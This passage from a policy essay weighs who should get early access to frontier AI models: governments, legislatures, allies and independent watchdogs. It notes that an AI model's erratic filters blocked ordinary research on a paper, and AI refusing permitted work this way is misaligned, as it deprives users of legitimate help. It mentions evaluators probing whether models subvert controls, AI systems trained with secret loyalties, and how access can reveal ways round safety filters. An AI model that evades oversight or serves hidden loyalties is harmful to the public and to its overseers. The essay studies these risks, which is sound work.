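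The main federal measure since then, the executive order of 2 June 2026, does not close these gaps. Its voluntary review is timed from a planned release, so it doesn't cover models that developers never intend to release. The state laws go furthest on internal use, but they concern catastrophic risk, so a developer that asked an unreleased model how to weaken a bill would ordinarily have nothing to report under them.

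Kwon and Casper think regulators could base duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work, regardless of whether the company calls it research. In response to the point about trade secrets, they note that banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already show regulators confidential information under legal protection. Copying those arrangements would take secure facilities and expert staff, which governments would have to pay for.

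### What developers offer instead

Developers reply that they already disclose a good deal voluntarily, whereas few industries report on their unreleased products. OpenAI published its account of the failures in internal use, and it has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. When it announced the research intern in September, it wrote that the public "needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing" inside frontier companies.

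A developer can control what outside testers publish even when it gives them deep access. METR (2026) had such access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication.

OpenAI offered more on September 12th, when Altman said that independent evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish what they found. In a vaguer formal announcement ten days later, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training and not only before launch, but it named no partner, date or terms of access, as Constantin notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026). Evaluators might do the most sensitive work in its offices. An accompanying document extended the assessments to internal deployment, gave developers time to fix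 problems before publication and let them request redactions, as Constantin describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

Some of the missing terms became public on 16 November, when OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's pilot. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, including during internal use. They will work under what Apollo, which also produced *AI Behind Closed Doors*, calls "scoped rules of access".

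Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the pilots fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Safety researchers told NPR much the same in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain publicly how such limits affect its work, a right many auditors lack.

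Anthropic's version has a different weakness, which is that its evaluator has financial ties to the company. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm and major customer for its coding tool, at least \$1 billion over five years to evaluate the company from inside. Anthropic itself wrote that such money should come from a pooled fund or from governments.

The OpenAI pilots address the worry that nobody outside can check whether an internal model is safe, but they do much less about unequal advice. The assessors are there to study the models' behaviour and the company's safeguards, and none of the published plans includes asking what staff use the models for. If an OpenAI employee mentioned to Apollo's team that colleagues were consulting an unreleased model about a pending bill, Apollo could publish that only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently.

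## The case for giving governments early access

The case for early access is that governments need some of the time with a model that its developer gets before release. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its staff had already spent fifteen weeks with a model of that class. By then the US government had been negotiating with the company for weeks over how to handle such models. A labour ministry or a tax office got Fable 5 on the day of release, along with everyone else.

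Governments could use early access to draft better rules. California and New York, for example, have yet to define what counts as using a model "extensively" inside a company. An official who has watched a department work with a frontier model for a month could define extensive use in terms a court can apply, such as how many staff rely on the model and how much of its work nobody checks. Without that experience, the official has to ask the developers, who will be bound by the definition.

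Officials are just as dependent on developers in negotiations. If a company argues that a proposed safeguard would make its model useless for ordinary work, an official with access to the model can switch the safeguard on and try it. If the company says some ability is years away, the official can test the model on it. Access would let a ministry check some claims it now has to take on trust, though it would not reveal the company's finances or release plans.

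Governments also need time to prepare for new models. Project Glasswing gave some companies time to fix their software, and the same reasoning applies outside cybersecurity. If a model can write thousands of plausible planning objections or benefit appeals in an afternoon, the agency that has to answer them needs time to change its forms and hire staff. Early access in 2026 was almost all for cyber defence, so it did little for these agencies.

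"Government access" can mean three things. Government testers could examine a model for dangers, government staff could work inside a developer and watch how it builds and uses its models, or officials could use the model for their own work, including for advice. Most current proposals concern testing.

### Access for testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, is developers' main contact for government testing. NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part through a task force on AI and national security. Developers sign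 the testing agreements voluntarily, and the June executive order added another voluntary route, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model.

Such tests are designed to find out whether a model is dangerous, and they tell officials much less about what it could do for a ministry or for the companies that the ministry regulates. An evaluator who learns that a model can exploit a flaw in a web browser still doesn't know whether it can forecast redundancies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that developers accept that a benchmark score is different from value in real operations. RUSI uses this to warn against assuming that access before release is always better. It also suggests that officials would learn things from a month of ordinary use that they would not learn from a month of tests.

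People disagree about whether testing should be compulsory. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May that developers could agree to share models with new abilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their plan for a Department of Energy programme covering any developer whose systems use more than a set amount of computing. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, a president would need an existing statutory power or a new law to impose such a scheme, and courts would quickly block an attempt that had neither. The export controls used against Fable 5 let the government stop a company from supplying a model, but did not give it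 the power to demand one.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that even a requirement to test models before release is effective only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The institute also questions plans to build an industry of private assessors from scratch, because it thinks government-run assessment could be faster and more independent with only about five frontier developers to cover. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, would help with capacity. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* would have the Commerce Department sponsor a new research centre to work on AI science, standards and security risks.

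The federation has also suggested two changes to the June order, under which the director of the NSA both helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models reach it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. One change would have the Department of War appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and government contracts, and limits on their outside work mean that they don't rely on money from developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This change would make the assessment more independent of developers, but would do less to make it independent of the executive, because the department would choose the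 assessors and already pays them.

The other change would have NIST publish criteria for trusted partner status, based on an organisation's function, after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. A hospital network that officials had turned down could then at least see which criterion it had failed. A parliamentary committee would benefit only if NIST counted making or overseeing laws as a relevant function, and the federation describes the status as a way to give models to critical infrastructure firms.

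Three current or forthcoming bills in Congress would go further than the order. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would be the least demanding for developers and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, much as the Trump administration already does informally.

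Both bills leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the July version of the FRONTIER Act, explains that Commerce would license these organisations to judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, and would itself intervene only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would then mostly read reports about models that others had used, whereas CAISI's staff have more direct contact with the models under the present voluntary agreements.

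### Government staff inside developers

The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft in early December, with Maloy as its only Republican backer. The evaluators would test each model before the company used it internally and again before it went on sale. Because developers are always building new models, the evaluators would probably be there more or less permanently. Their authority would come from a statute, so a company could not make them leave at the end of a pilot, as OpenAI could with Apollo's team.

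Testing before internal use would close the gap left by rules that begin at release. A developer that never released its best model would still have to show it to the government. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such limits, officials would need to know what a company's staff do with unreleased models, which outsiders currently can't reliably find out.

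Supporters of outside monitors disagree on who should employ them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and said that only legislation could make every company accept them. His December bill then relied on independent organisations, whereas the SAFE AI draft uses civil servants. Maloy described the aim as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The White House also favours outsiders for now. One of its bodies, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

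The draft's largest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028. Anthropic went from using Mythos Preview internally to selling Fable 5.2 in about nine months, so developers could release several generations of models before then.

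Embedded evaluators would be there to examine the model, so they would still not have it as an adviser. But they would learn what the strongest adviser can do as early as the company's own staff do, and they might also see what those staff ask it. How much this helped the rest of government would depend on what the evaluators could pass on. For example, an evaluator could usefully warn a drafting team that a new model plans negotiations well, but not if confidentiality rules let evaluators report only on catastrophic risks.

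### Working access for officials

The three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would have government examine frontier models but would not give officials one for their own work. The same is true of the federation's proposed changes to the order.

Governments already use these models under ordinary contracts, and some of that use goes well beyond office work. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* refers to reports that Claude played a part in the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in the war with Iran. This is full working access, because a soldier who plans a raid with a model is using it for his own work. But as far as outsiders know, the access isn't early, and it isn't clear that the officials who write AI rules have it.

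A proposal for early working access would have to specify who would use the model, what for and when, and no bill has yet covered these points. The natural users are small policy teams in the ministries that regulate AI or deal with its effects. They would use the model to test draft rules, forecast how companies might respond and prepare for talks. Access would need to begin when the developer's staff start working with the model, or soon after its safeguards are ready, and continue until general release. With only a 30-day window shortly before launch, officials would lack the model for most of the time the developer's staff were using it before release.

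A purchase contract would be the simplest legal basis for early access because it needs no new law. But the developer could refuse to sign it or let it lapse during a dispute, especially since the ministry would be buying help in bargaining against the developer. A statute would remove the developer's veto, but Congress has not yet passed even a testing requirement. The executive order might already allow some early access, if its secret framework lets reviewers use a covered model for work other than the review.

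Secrecy would also be a problem. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order requires nondisclosure and intellectual property protections for models under review. These protections make sense for testers, but US agencies normally have to explain their reasons when they make a rule. An official who had relied on an unreleased model might be unable to say publicly where part of the analysis came from, which a court reviewing the rule would want to know. Any scheme for working access would need to let officials disclose that they had used a model and what they had asked it, even if the model's technical details stayed confidential.

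### An advantage for the executive alone

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, the NSA is part of the Department of War, and the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for a regulator inside Commerce. Giving "the government" early access would in practice mean giving the president's officials the models before Congress, the courts, the opposition party and other countries.

Forethought's paper explains why this could weaken the limits on a government's power. It focuses mostly on areas where only governments may act, such as the military, intelligence and criminal punishment. Companies cannot supervise the use of AI in these areas well, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Legislatures often lack both access and technical capacity. AI systems would replace some of the people who might have refused an unlawful order, as several South Korean commanders did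 during the 2024 crisis. The slowness of large bureaucracies has also historically limited how much any leader could impose on a country.

An AI adviser doesn't command troops, so the most alarming of these cases are quite different from a policy team using a good forecasting tool. The points about refusal and slowness apply better to advisers. A president who wants to get round a court ruling or delay an election needs lawyers and analysts to work out how, and any of them can object, resign or talk to a journalist. With a strong enough AI adviser, the president would need fewer of them.

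Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the general argument for sharing access in 2025, in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*. The dangers they identify include a small group gaining exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities, and secret loyalty, where somebody trains a system to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. Their proposals include audits for secret loyalties, security that even senior executives cannot bypass, and sharing capabilities with several independent stakeholders. Their argument counts equally against a developer that keeps its best model to itself and a government that takes the model and lets nobody else have it.

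The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives a more everyday example. Because there are no public criteria, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, refuse the Democratic National Committee, and keep both decisions secret. The think tank often criticizes President Trump, and it presents this as a hypothetical, with no evidence that it has happened. The James Madison Institute raised a similar concern from the right, warning that a regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

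Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January, so the balance between the branches will soon be a practical concern. The committees that question the administration about AI would then be using public models, while the administration would get the next ones a month early. That lead could matter in the last weeks before an election or a budget deadline, though thirty days is short for most purposes. Longer reviews would make it matter more.

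Placing government staff inside developers raises the same problem in another form. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* suggested, without endorsing the idea, that in a cynical world a leader who feared a coup would install allies to supervise the developers. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the officer who licenses the private verifiers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The president could therefore influence who judges the developers even where no civil servant does the testing. The secretary could also suspend a model even inside the company that built it, according to another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

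The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred new state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could in principle write an access rule for its own officials.

### Security and open politics

RUSI objects to how governments make these decisions. It borrows the term "securitisation" from security studies. Leaders treat an issue as an existential threat, which then justifies exceptional measures that a smaller group decides without the usual debate and disclosure. National security officials now decide who may use a model and when. RUSI sees securitisation in the June order, the directive against Fable 5, and smaller signs such as Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

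RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some government attention and that government access to models is neither new nor necessarily illegitimate, but it objects to the terms of that access. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate it, including by appointing independent experts. The articles that grant these powers are public, and a company can dispute them. The American order, by contrast, relies on a classified threshold and on criteria that outsiders cannot see.

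Private terms also weaken the companies, because without a common standard each developer has to negotiate with the US government alone. A developer that the government has just labelled a supply chain risk, as it did Anthropic, is in a poor position to refuse its demands. Other developers may not want to refuse, because giving the government early access can help them win contracts. RUSI thinks a shared standard would give companies firmer grounds for resisting political pressure. For AI strategic advisers, published rules would have to state whether officials may use a model to plan policy.

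There is good reason to keep the exact tests for cyberattack ability secret, since publishing them would help developers train for them and might help attackers. That reasoning doesn't apply to the rules on who gets a model and what they may do with it. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but asks for disclosure, judicial review and a possible override by Congress whenever that happens.

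### Advisers for legislatures and courts

One way to reduce the risk that only the executive has the strongest adviser is to give it to the other branches too. Forethought proposes training for lawmakers and judges, tools built for their work, and fellowships that bring technical experts into Congress. It also proposes bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to advise it on science and technology and stopped funding in 1995.

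These measures would help Congress make better use of the models it can already buy, but Forethought doesn't say when Congress should get the newest ones. The sharing principle in *AI-enabled coups* suggests that Congress should get them on the same day as the executive. A revived technology office could hold the account and run scenarios for any committee that asked. It would have to serve the minority party on the same terms as the majority, or the problem of the two national committees would recur within Congress. The added security risk seems manageable if staff send questions to a model on a secure server, since they would never hold the model itself.

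The case for giving courts early access is harder to make. Judges would need technical help to review a decision to block a model, especially if the government's evidence were secret, but the models come from the companies in the dispute. Anthropic has been fighting the Department of War in court this year, and a judge who asked Claude about that case would be consulting one party's product. A court could use an adviser from an uninvolved developer, though a ruling on who may release frontier models would affect that developer too. Judges may do better to rely on independent human experts in such cases and use AI tools for more routine work.

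Other proposals would let Congress see how the executive uses its own AI advisers. Forethought wants agencies to keep full logs of their AI use as federal records, so that the government has a record even when the AI company is forbidden to keep one. AI systems would scan the logs and send anything suspicious to a court or congressional committee. This could make an AI adviser easier to audit than a human one, since it leaves a written record of its work. A president would probably argue that questions to an AI adviser deserve the same confidentiality as a conversation with an aide, and Congress would then have to fight to get the most important records.

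The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, is the obvious body to inspect such systems, and Forethought wants it to have more capacity to do so in national security. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the GAO would report each year on whether AI companies' auditors were staying independent, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Checking how the government itself uses AI would be a larger job and would require access to classified work. Forethought also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers who speak to Congress, which might matter more than the audits because auditors need some idea of where to look.

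Forethought acknowledges that such rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and it considers this a real drawback when rival states may not have similar limits. Logging and equal access for Congress would do little to slow adoption, because neither prevents an official from using a model on the day it arrives.

### Access for allies

Other countries cannot rely on Congress to represent them. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By then the US government had already asked developers to withhold models from British testers and then withdrawn the request.

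An alliance could agree that each member's testing body gets a new model at the same time and that a small number of its officials may use it for their own work. The United States would give up a few weeks' lead over its allies but might keep them as customers in return. RUSI expects the events of June to push other governments towards models they control, and mentions a British coalition including BAE Systems and Thales that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. It questions how independent such projects can be. Countries with less money may turn to open-weight models instead, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

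The European Union has the strongest claim to access that doesn't depend on American goodwill, because the AI Office's powers are already law. RUSI reports that developers are still reluctant to give the office access, since it also regulates them. The office's powers cover only evaluation, so Commission staff who want an AI adviser for their next talks with a developer have to use the models that the developer sells to everyone.

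## The case for giving independent researchers and watchdogs the same models as developers' staff

The EU's AI Office can demand to evaluate a developer's model, but independent researchers and watchdogs cannot, and most of them do their own work with whatever models are on public sale. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo argued that they should have the same access as developers' staff. *I can’t think of great interventions for ensuring third-party model access* (Nardo, 2026) then considers how to achieve this. Nardo would consider the gap small enough if an outside group preferred working 20% faster with its current model to switching to the one insiders use.

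Nardo's list of possible recipients includes evaluators such as METR and Apollo, forecasters, grantmakers, academic groups and people working on ways to verify a slowdown in AI development. The list is deliberately long, but Nardo says three to five groups might account for most of the benefit.

Nardo's proposal leaves out governments because of the leverage they already have, and Nardo is also a little worried about them having much better models than the public. It leaves out the public too, although Nardo thinks similar access for everyone would probably help prevent concentrations of power. However, the list of possible recipients does include some government bodies, namely CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office.

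### Why outside groups would need the strongest models

Independent researchers and watchdogs could use these models for work that developers won't do or can't do credibly. A developer has little reason to look for evidence of its own recklessness, and few people would trust its verdict if it did. Nardo expects outsiders to matter most on work that goes somewhat against developers' interests. One commenter added that developers' own staff should care too, because only one company can be in the lead when safety work matters most, so most people who do that work will probably be somewhere else. Even the leading company might limit its best model to a small circle of employees.

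Outside groups are also short of people. In *The situation we are in*, the blogger haggstrom quotes a complaint that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and can't keep up with the assessments that companies and governments request. Nardo expects outsiders to have billions of dollars, mostly from philanthropists, and thinks AI labour is the most promising use of the money. Suppose a watchdog has 20 staff. A model that triples their output gives it the equivalent of 60 people, while one that adds half gives it 30, so with the weaker model it would have to double its staff to catch up. Nardo thinks parity of access might be worth more than a tenfold increase in headcount.

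Most of that gain disappears if outsiders have much weaker models in the months when their work matters most. Nardo expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and guesses that the internal ones could then provide from 2 to 60 times as much uplift as public ones.

The case for equal access is stronger for technical work than for strategy. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to check. Policy advice is hard to check. Nardo also treats lobbying as low-uplift work and model auditing as high-uplift work, so a campaign group preparing for a hearing would lose less by using a public model than an auditor would. That could change soon, because Nardo expects substantial uplift even on conceptual work within 18 months.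 The case also assumes that the decisive period is fairly short. If the important decisions about AI are spread over many years, being a few months behind matters much less.

### What outside groups had in 2026

Evaluators could examine models that nobody else outside the developer had, but often for only a few days. According to miclchen's list of testing times, the UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

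miclchen compiled the list with Claude and only spot-checked it, and many developers never disclose how long testers had. The entries that other documents also cover hold up. METR (2025) confirms that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the list has it, though the list credits their paper to a different lead author. They warn that with little time and limited access, evaluators can miss dangerous abilities.

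Access to the models as research tools was rarer. Nardo knew of no outside group that could use the best internal models to speed up its own research, even among those with good enough security to test them. METR may come closest. It accepts no payment for its assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens for "evaluations, research, and engineering". The disclosure doesn't specify whether the research and engineering involve unreleased models.

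Developers used to give outsiders access more readily. One commenter on Nardo's first post recalled that outsiders could get the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, by sending a Slack message. Few did, because the finished product was much more useful. Another commenter said that access to an unreleased model may now require government approval.

The best model available to everyone else was Fable, whose safeguards sometimes blocked ordinary research. The Forethought researcher who complained of this in July was sure that the filters on cyberattacks and AI research were not responsible. In a separate report, Fable refused to discuss a Forethought paper's claim that the human brain is undertrained by the standards of AI models, and the conversation was switched to a weaker model. The paper was about AI that improves itself. Someone who tried to reproduce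 the problem got a normal explanation of the paper until Fable began writing about spiking neural networks, a design modelled on biology, which triggered the filter. The same subject was not blocked in Anthropic's coding tool.

Other users disagreed about how common the blocks were. One called Fable unusable for some research on how models are trained, but admitted giving up after a few attempts. Another had put about two million tokens of similar work through it that day with no blocks. These few individual reports concern a version that Anthropic has since replaced, so they can't show how often Fable 5.2 refuses policy work. They do suggest that the filters were erratic, which a group facing a deadline can't easily plan around.

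OpenAI and Anthropic both let vetted cybersecurity organisations apply for looser cyber safeguards. A commenter recalled no equivalent for research on AI itself, and Apollo did not have access to Fable without its filters on AI research. Anthropic's vetted biology access is for life scientists, so it does not cover a think tank whose questions about pandemic policy trigger a biology filter.

### What the EU code requires

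The EU's code of practice includes written provisions on evaluators' access. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the AI Act. The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on new general-purpose models since August 2026, according to the timetable in AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from Portugal's trade agency.

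The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers that sign it to have independent external evaluators assess their most advanced models. A developer is exempt if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none, or if the new model is no riskier than an earlier one that has already passed. The second exemption requires the new model to score roughly no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, so a new frontier model would rarely qualify.

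Evaluators are entitled to "adequate access to the model to conduct the model evaluations". Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also get information such as the model's standing instructions and past test results. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable length of time for most risks and evaluation methods. Three working days with Opus 4.6 was far less than that, though this was before the AI Office had enforcement powers.

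Nardo thinks the code's clause on resources could reasonably oblige developers to let evaluators use a model as well as study it. In Nardo's paraphrase, developers must supply "Resources, including compute, engineering support, and staffing", which sounds like an open list that might include an AI model. The official text is narrower, listing "adequate compute budgets", "adequate staffing" and "adequate engineering budgets and support" for the evaluations that the code requires.

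Nardo's reading is strongest for engineering support. The code mentions help with inspecting results and fixing software bugs, and AI agents can now do much of that, so an evaluator could reasonably ask for a strong model. But the developer could offer human engineers instead, or reply that a model already on sale to the public is adequate. Even if the evaluator got the stronger model, it could use it only for that evaluation. Under this clause, Apollo could not use the model to plan next year's research, and a charity that does no evaluations would not get access at all.

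An evaluator given generous working access might even lose its status as independent. The code defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. If a group ran most of its work on one developer's unreleased model, a regulator could reasonably ask whether it was still operationally independent.

The code is more useful for finding out how good a new adviser is. It lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the abilities that can create systemic risk, so evaluators have grounds to test for these before release. If evaluators could publish the results, a ministry or charity would at least know how much better the developer's adviser was than its own.

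### Ways to get working access

Nardo went through ten possible routes to parity and thought none of them was great, mostly because none seemed likely to last.

Nardo ranks persuading developers' employees highest among the ways outsiders could get access. When outsiders have had special access, an individual employee or a small team has usually arranged it. A group could therefore write a two-page memo for a sympathetic employee to forward, explaining how its work helps the company. This takes little effort, but employees can't commit the company to providing access, and Nardo worries that managers will tell those employees access is coming and then not provide it. A group trying to prove that a developer is reckless also can't honestly write such a memo.

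Access would depend less on personal connections if developers published a policy for granting it. Each exception currently needs its own negotiation, which Nardo fears would take too long once a delay of a few months matters. A developer could still change a published policy, but not secretly. Nardo suggests that developers could jointly commit to giving METR their best models to help it audit their competitors. METR could then investigate a company without relying on that company's own product. Developers might agree to this together, though probably not one at a time. The drawback of a written policy is that a company has to defend it, and so may choose stricter rules than it would have applied privately.

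Small groups often don't know whom to ask for access. Nardo proposes an organisation that would negotiate for them, learn each developer's rules and help its clients meet security requirements. The organisation would need capable people who have other valuable things to do, and pooling requests would not by itself give a developer a reason to agree.

Outside groups could use computing power to bargain for access, by buying a data centre and renting it to a developer only in return for its best models. Nardo considers this the most durable route, and thinks the groups may need to own the chips outright because a developer or supplier could break a contract. It would be very expensive (Nardo's example is a \$1 billion business), and it would fail if the government barred the developer from sharing the model. A watchdog that came to rely on rent from the company it watches would also have trouble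 meeting the EU code's test of financial independence, and the developer would be using the watchdog's chips to help build its next model.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, has proposed "pseudo-employees", outsiders who would have many of the attributes of staff, which might include the internal models, a company laptop and a desk, but no shares in the company. Greenblatt had earlier had a similar role as a contractor at Anthropic, with employee-level access for a study of scheming in Claude 3 Opus. Nardo likes the idea and points to bank regulators who work full-time inside the banks they supervise. But pseudo-employees would probably have to sign strict non-disclosure agreements and could work with only one developer each. Nardo guesses that they could make up at most about 5% of a workforce, which he puts at "only a hundred or so" people at Anthropic, although 5% of his figure of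 roughly 5,000 employees would be 250. The OpenAI pilots announced in November put Apollo's staff in a similar position, except that they are there to assess OpenAI's models and controls.

A law could require access from developers that don't want to give it. Nardo would argue for it to legislators on the grounds of checks and balances. If outsiders argue only that better models would make them more productive, a developer can answer that the security risk isn't worth it, or give access only to groups that won't challenge it. Legislators understood why Project Glasswing mattered, but they may see less value in speculative research, and a government may dislike some of these groups' aims. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills give outsiders a role as verifiers, which means testing models.

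Groups could also try to remove likely obstacles in advance, for example by improving their security. Nardo thinks this is unlikely to help because the obstacles are hard to predict. Before Mythos Preview, Nardo would have guessed that security was the biggest one. Anthropic then chose Glasswing partners based on the code they maintained, and soon afterwards the government made nationality the condition. Better security would not have helped a research group meet either condition. If a large gap in access opened anyway, Nardo thinks the best workaround would be for outsiders to take jobs at developers. They would have the models but give up much of the neutrality and freedom to speak that made their outside work valuable.

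### Relying on a developer's goodwill

METR's experience illustrates this dependence. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reported an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and said the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It still warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies in its spring risk report on four developers. According to a reader's comment on that report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently and that it had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships.

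But METR's dependence has not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One complaint was that Anthropic had cited a survey of model use that provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and other problems. Anthropic still worked with METR on an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and in October METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

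METR is well placed to keep its access, because a developer gains credibility from its tests and would attract attention by cutting it off. A group campaigning to halt AI development offers a developer nothing comparable. As a rough test of whether a future model is widely available, Nardo suggested asking whether PauseAI UK, which campaigns for such a halt, can use it. It can if the model is on ordinary public sale, but if access were by invitation, PauseAI would probably be among the last invited.

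Relying on developers' goodwill can also affect what groups say about access. In the discussion under Nardo's first post, one commenter thought METR had good reason not to disclose any special access, because other groups would then pester developers for the same. The commenter argued that access should burden developers as little as possible, since outsiders were "relying solely on their goodwill". Another commenter objected that safety groups were making the developers' arguments for them, and that a developer could easily refuse extra requests. The second view seems stronger, because if groups with access keep quiet about it, those without it can't tell whether they are missing anything, and nobody can see whom the developer favours.

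### Security and the choice of groups

Outside access creates security risks. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models. If the key had been for an unreleased model without safeguards, the thieves could have used that model. Charnock and colleagues describe subtler leaks. Someone who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters may learn how to get round them, and detailed data about its outputs can reveal its size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another.

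Most of these risks come from the deep access that testing requires, and a policy group that only wants advice does not need that access. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, minimum permissions and records of what each user did, which would all suit working access. One commenter on Nardo's post argued that a developer could keep the added risk small if there were one outsider with access for every five employees.

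However, if a watchdog asks a developer's model how to win a vote on a bill the developer opposes, its plan will be stored on the developer's servers. The EU code forbids developers to store or analyse evaluators' test runs without permission. An agreement on working access would need a similar promise and some independent way to check that developers keep it. Without these, the groups with most reason to want a strong adviser would be unwise to share their plans with the model.

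Even with good security, someone has to choose which groups get access. Nardo expects developers to worry about looking biased if they help their friends, especially when the friends work on something obscure. Developers could also pick weak or friendly critics and then point to them as proof of openness. The policy Nardo wants would cover organisations "trying to make the future go well", and Nardo admits that nobody could apply that criterion objectively. A group that wants to speed up AI development would describe itself in the same words.

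Nardo's list comes largely from the AI safety community and names no trade union, consumer group or newspaper, although all three take part in arguments over AI rules. If only the listed groups got developers' models, they would catch up with developers but also gain an advantage over the rest of civil society. A rule based on function, like the one the Federation of American Scientists has proposed for the government's trusted partners, would be easier to defend. It could cover any organisation that audits AI systems or that a legislature has asked for evidence on AI, whatever its views. That would still favour established groups, and someone independent of both the developers and the applicants would have to decide who met the rule.

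## The case for public access and public-interest advisers

Giving the whole public access to a model avoids having to decide which watchdogs deserve it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that if any of a developer's employees can use a model, the public must be able to use it too, through an API (the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model). Other writers want advisers that work for citizens and answer to them, whichever model they run on. The two proposals are independent, since a public-interest adviser could be useful without the newest model, and developers could sell the newest model to the public without anyone running it in the public interest.

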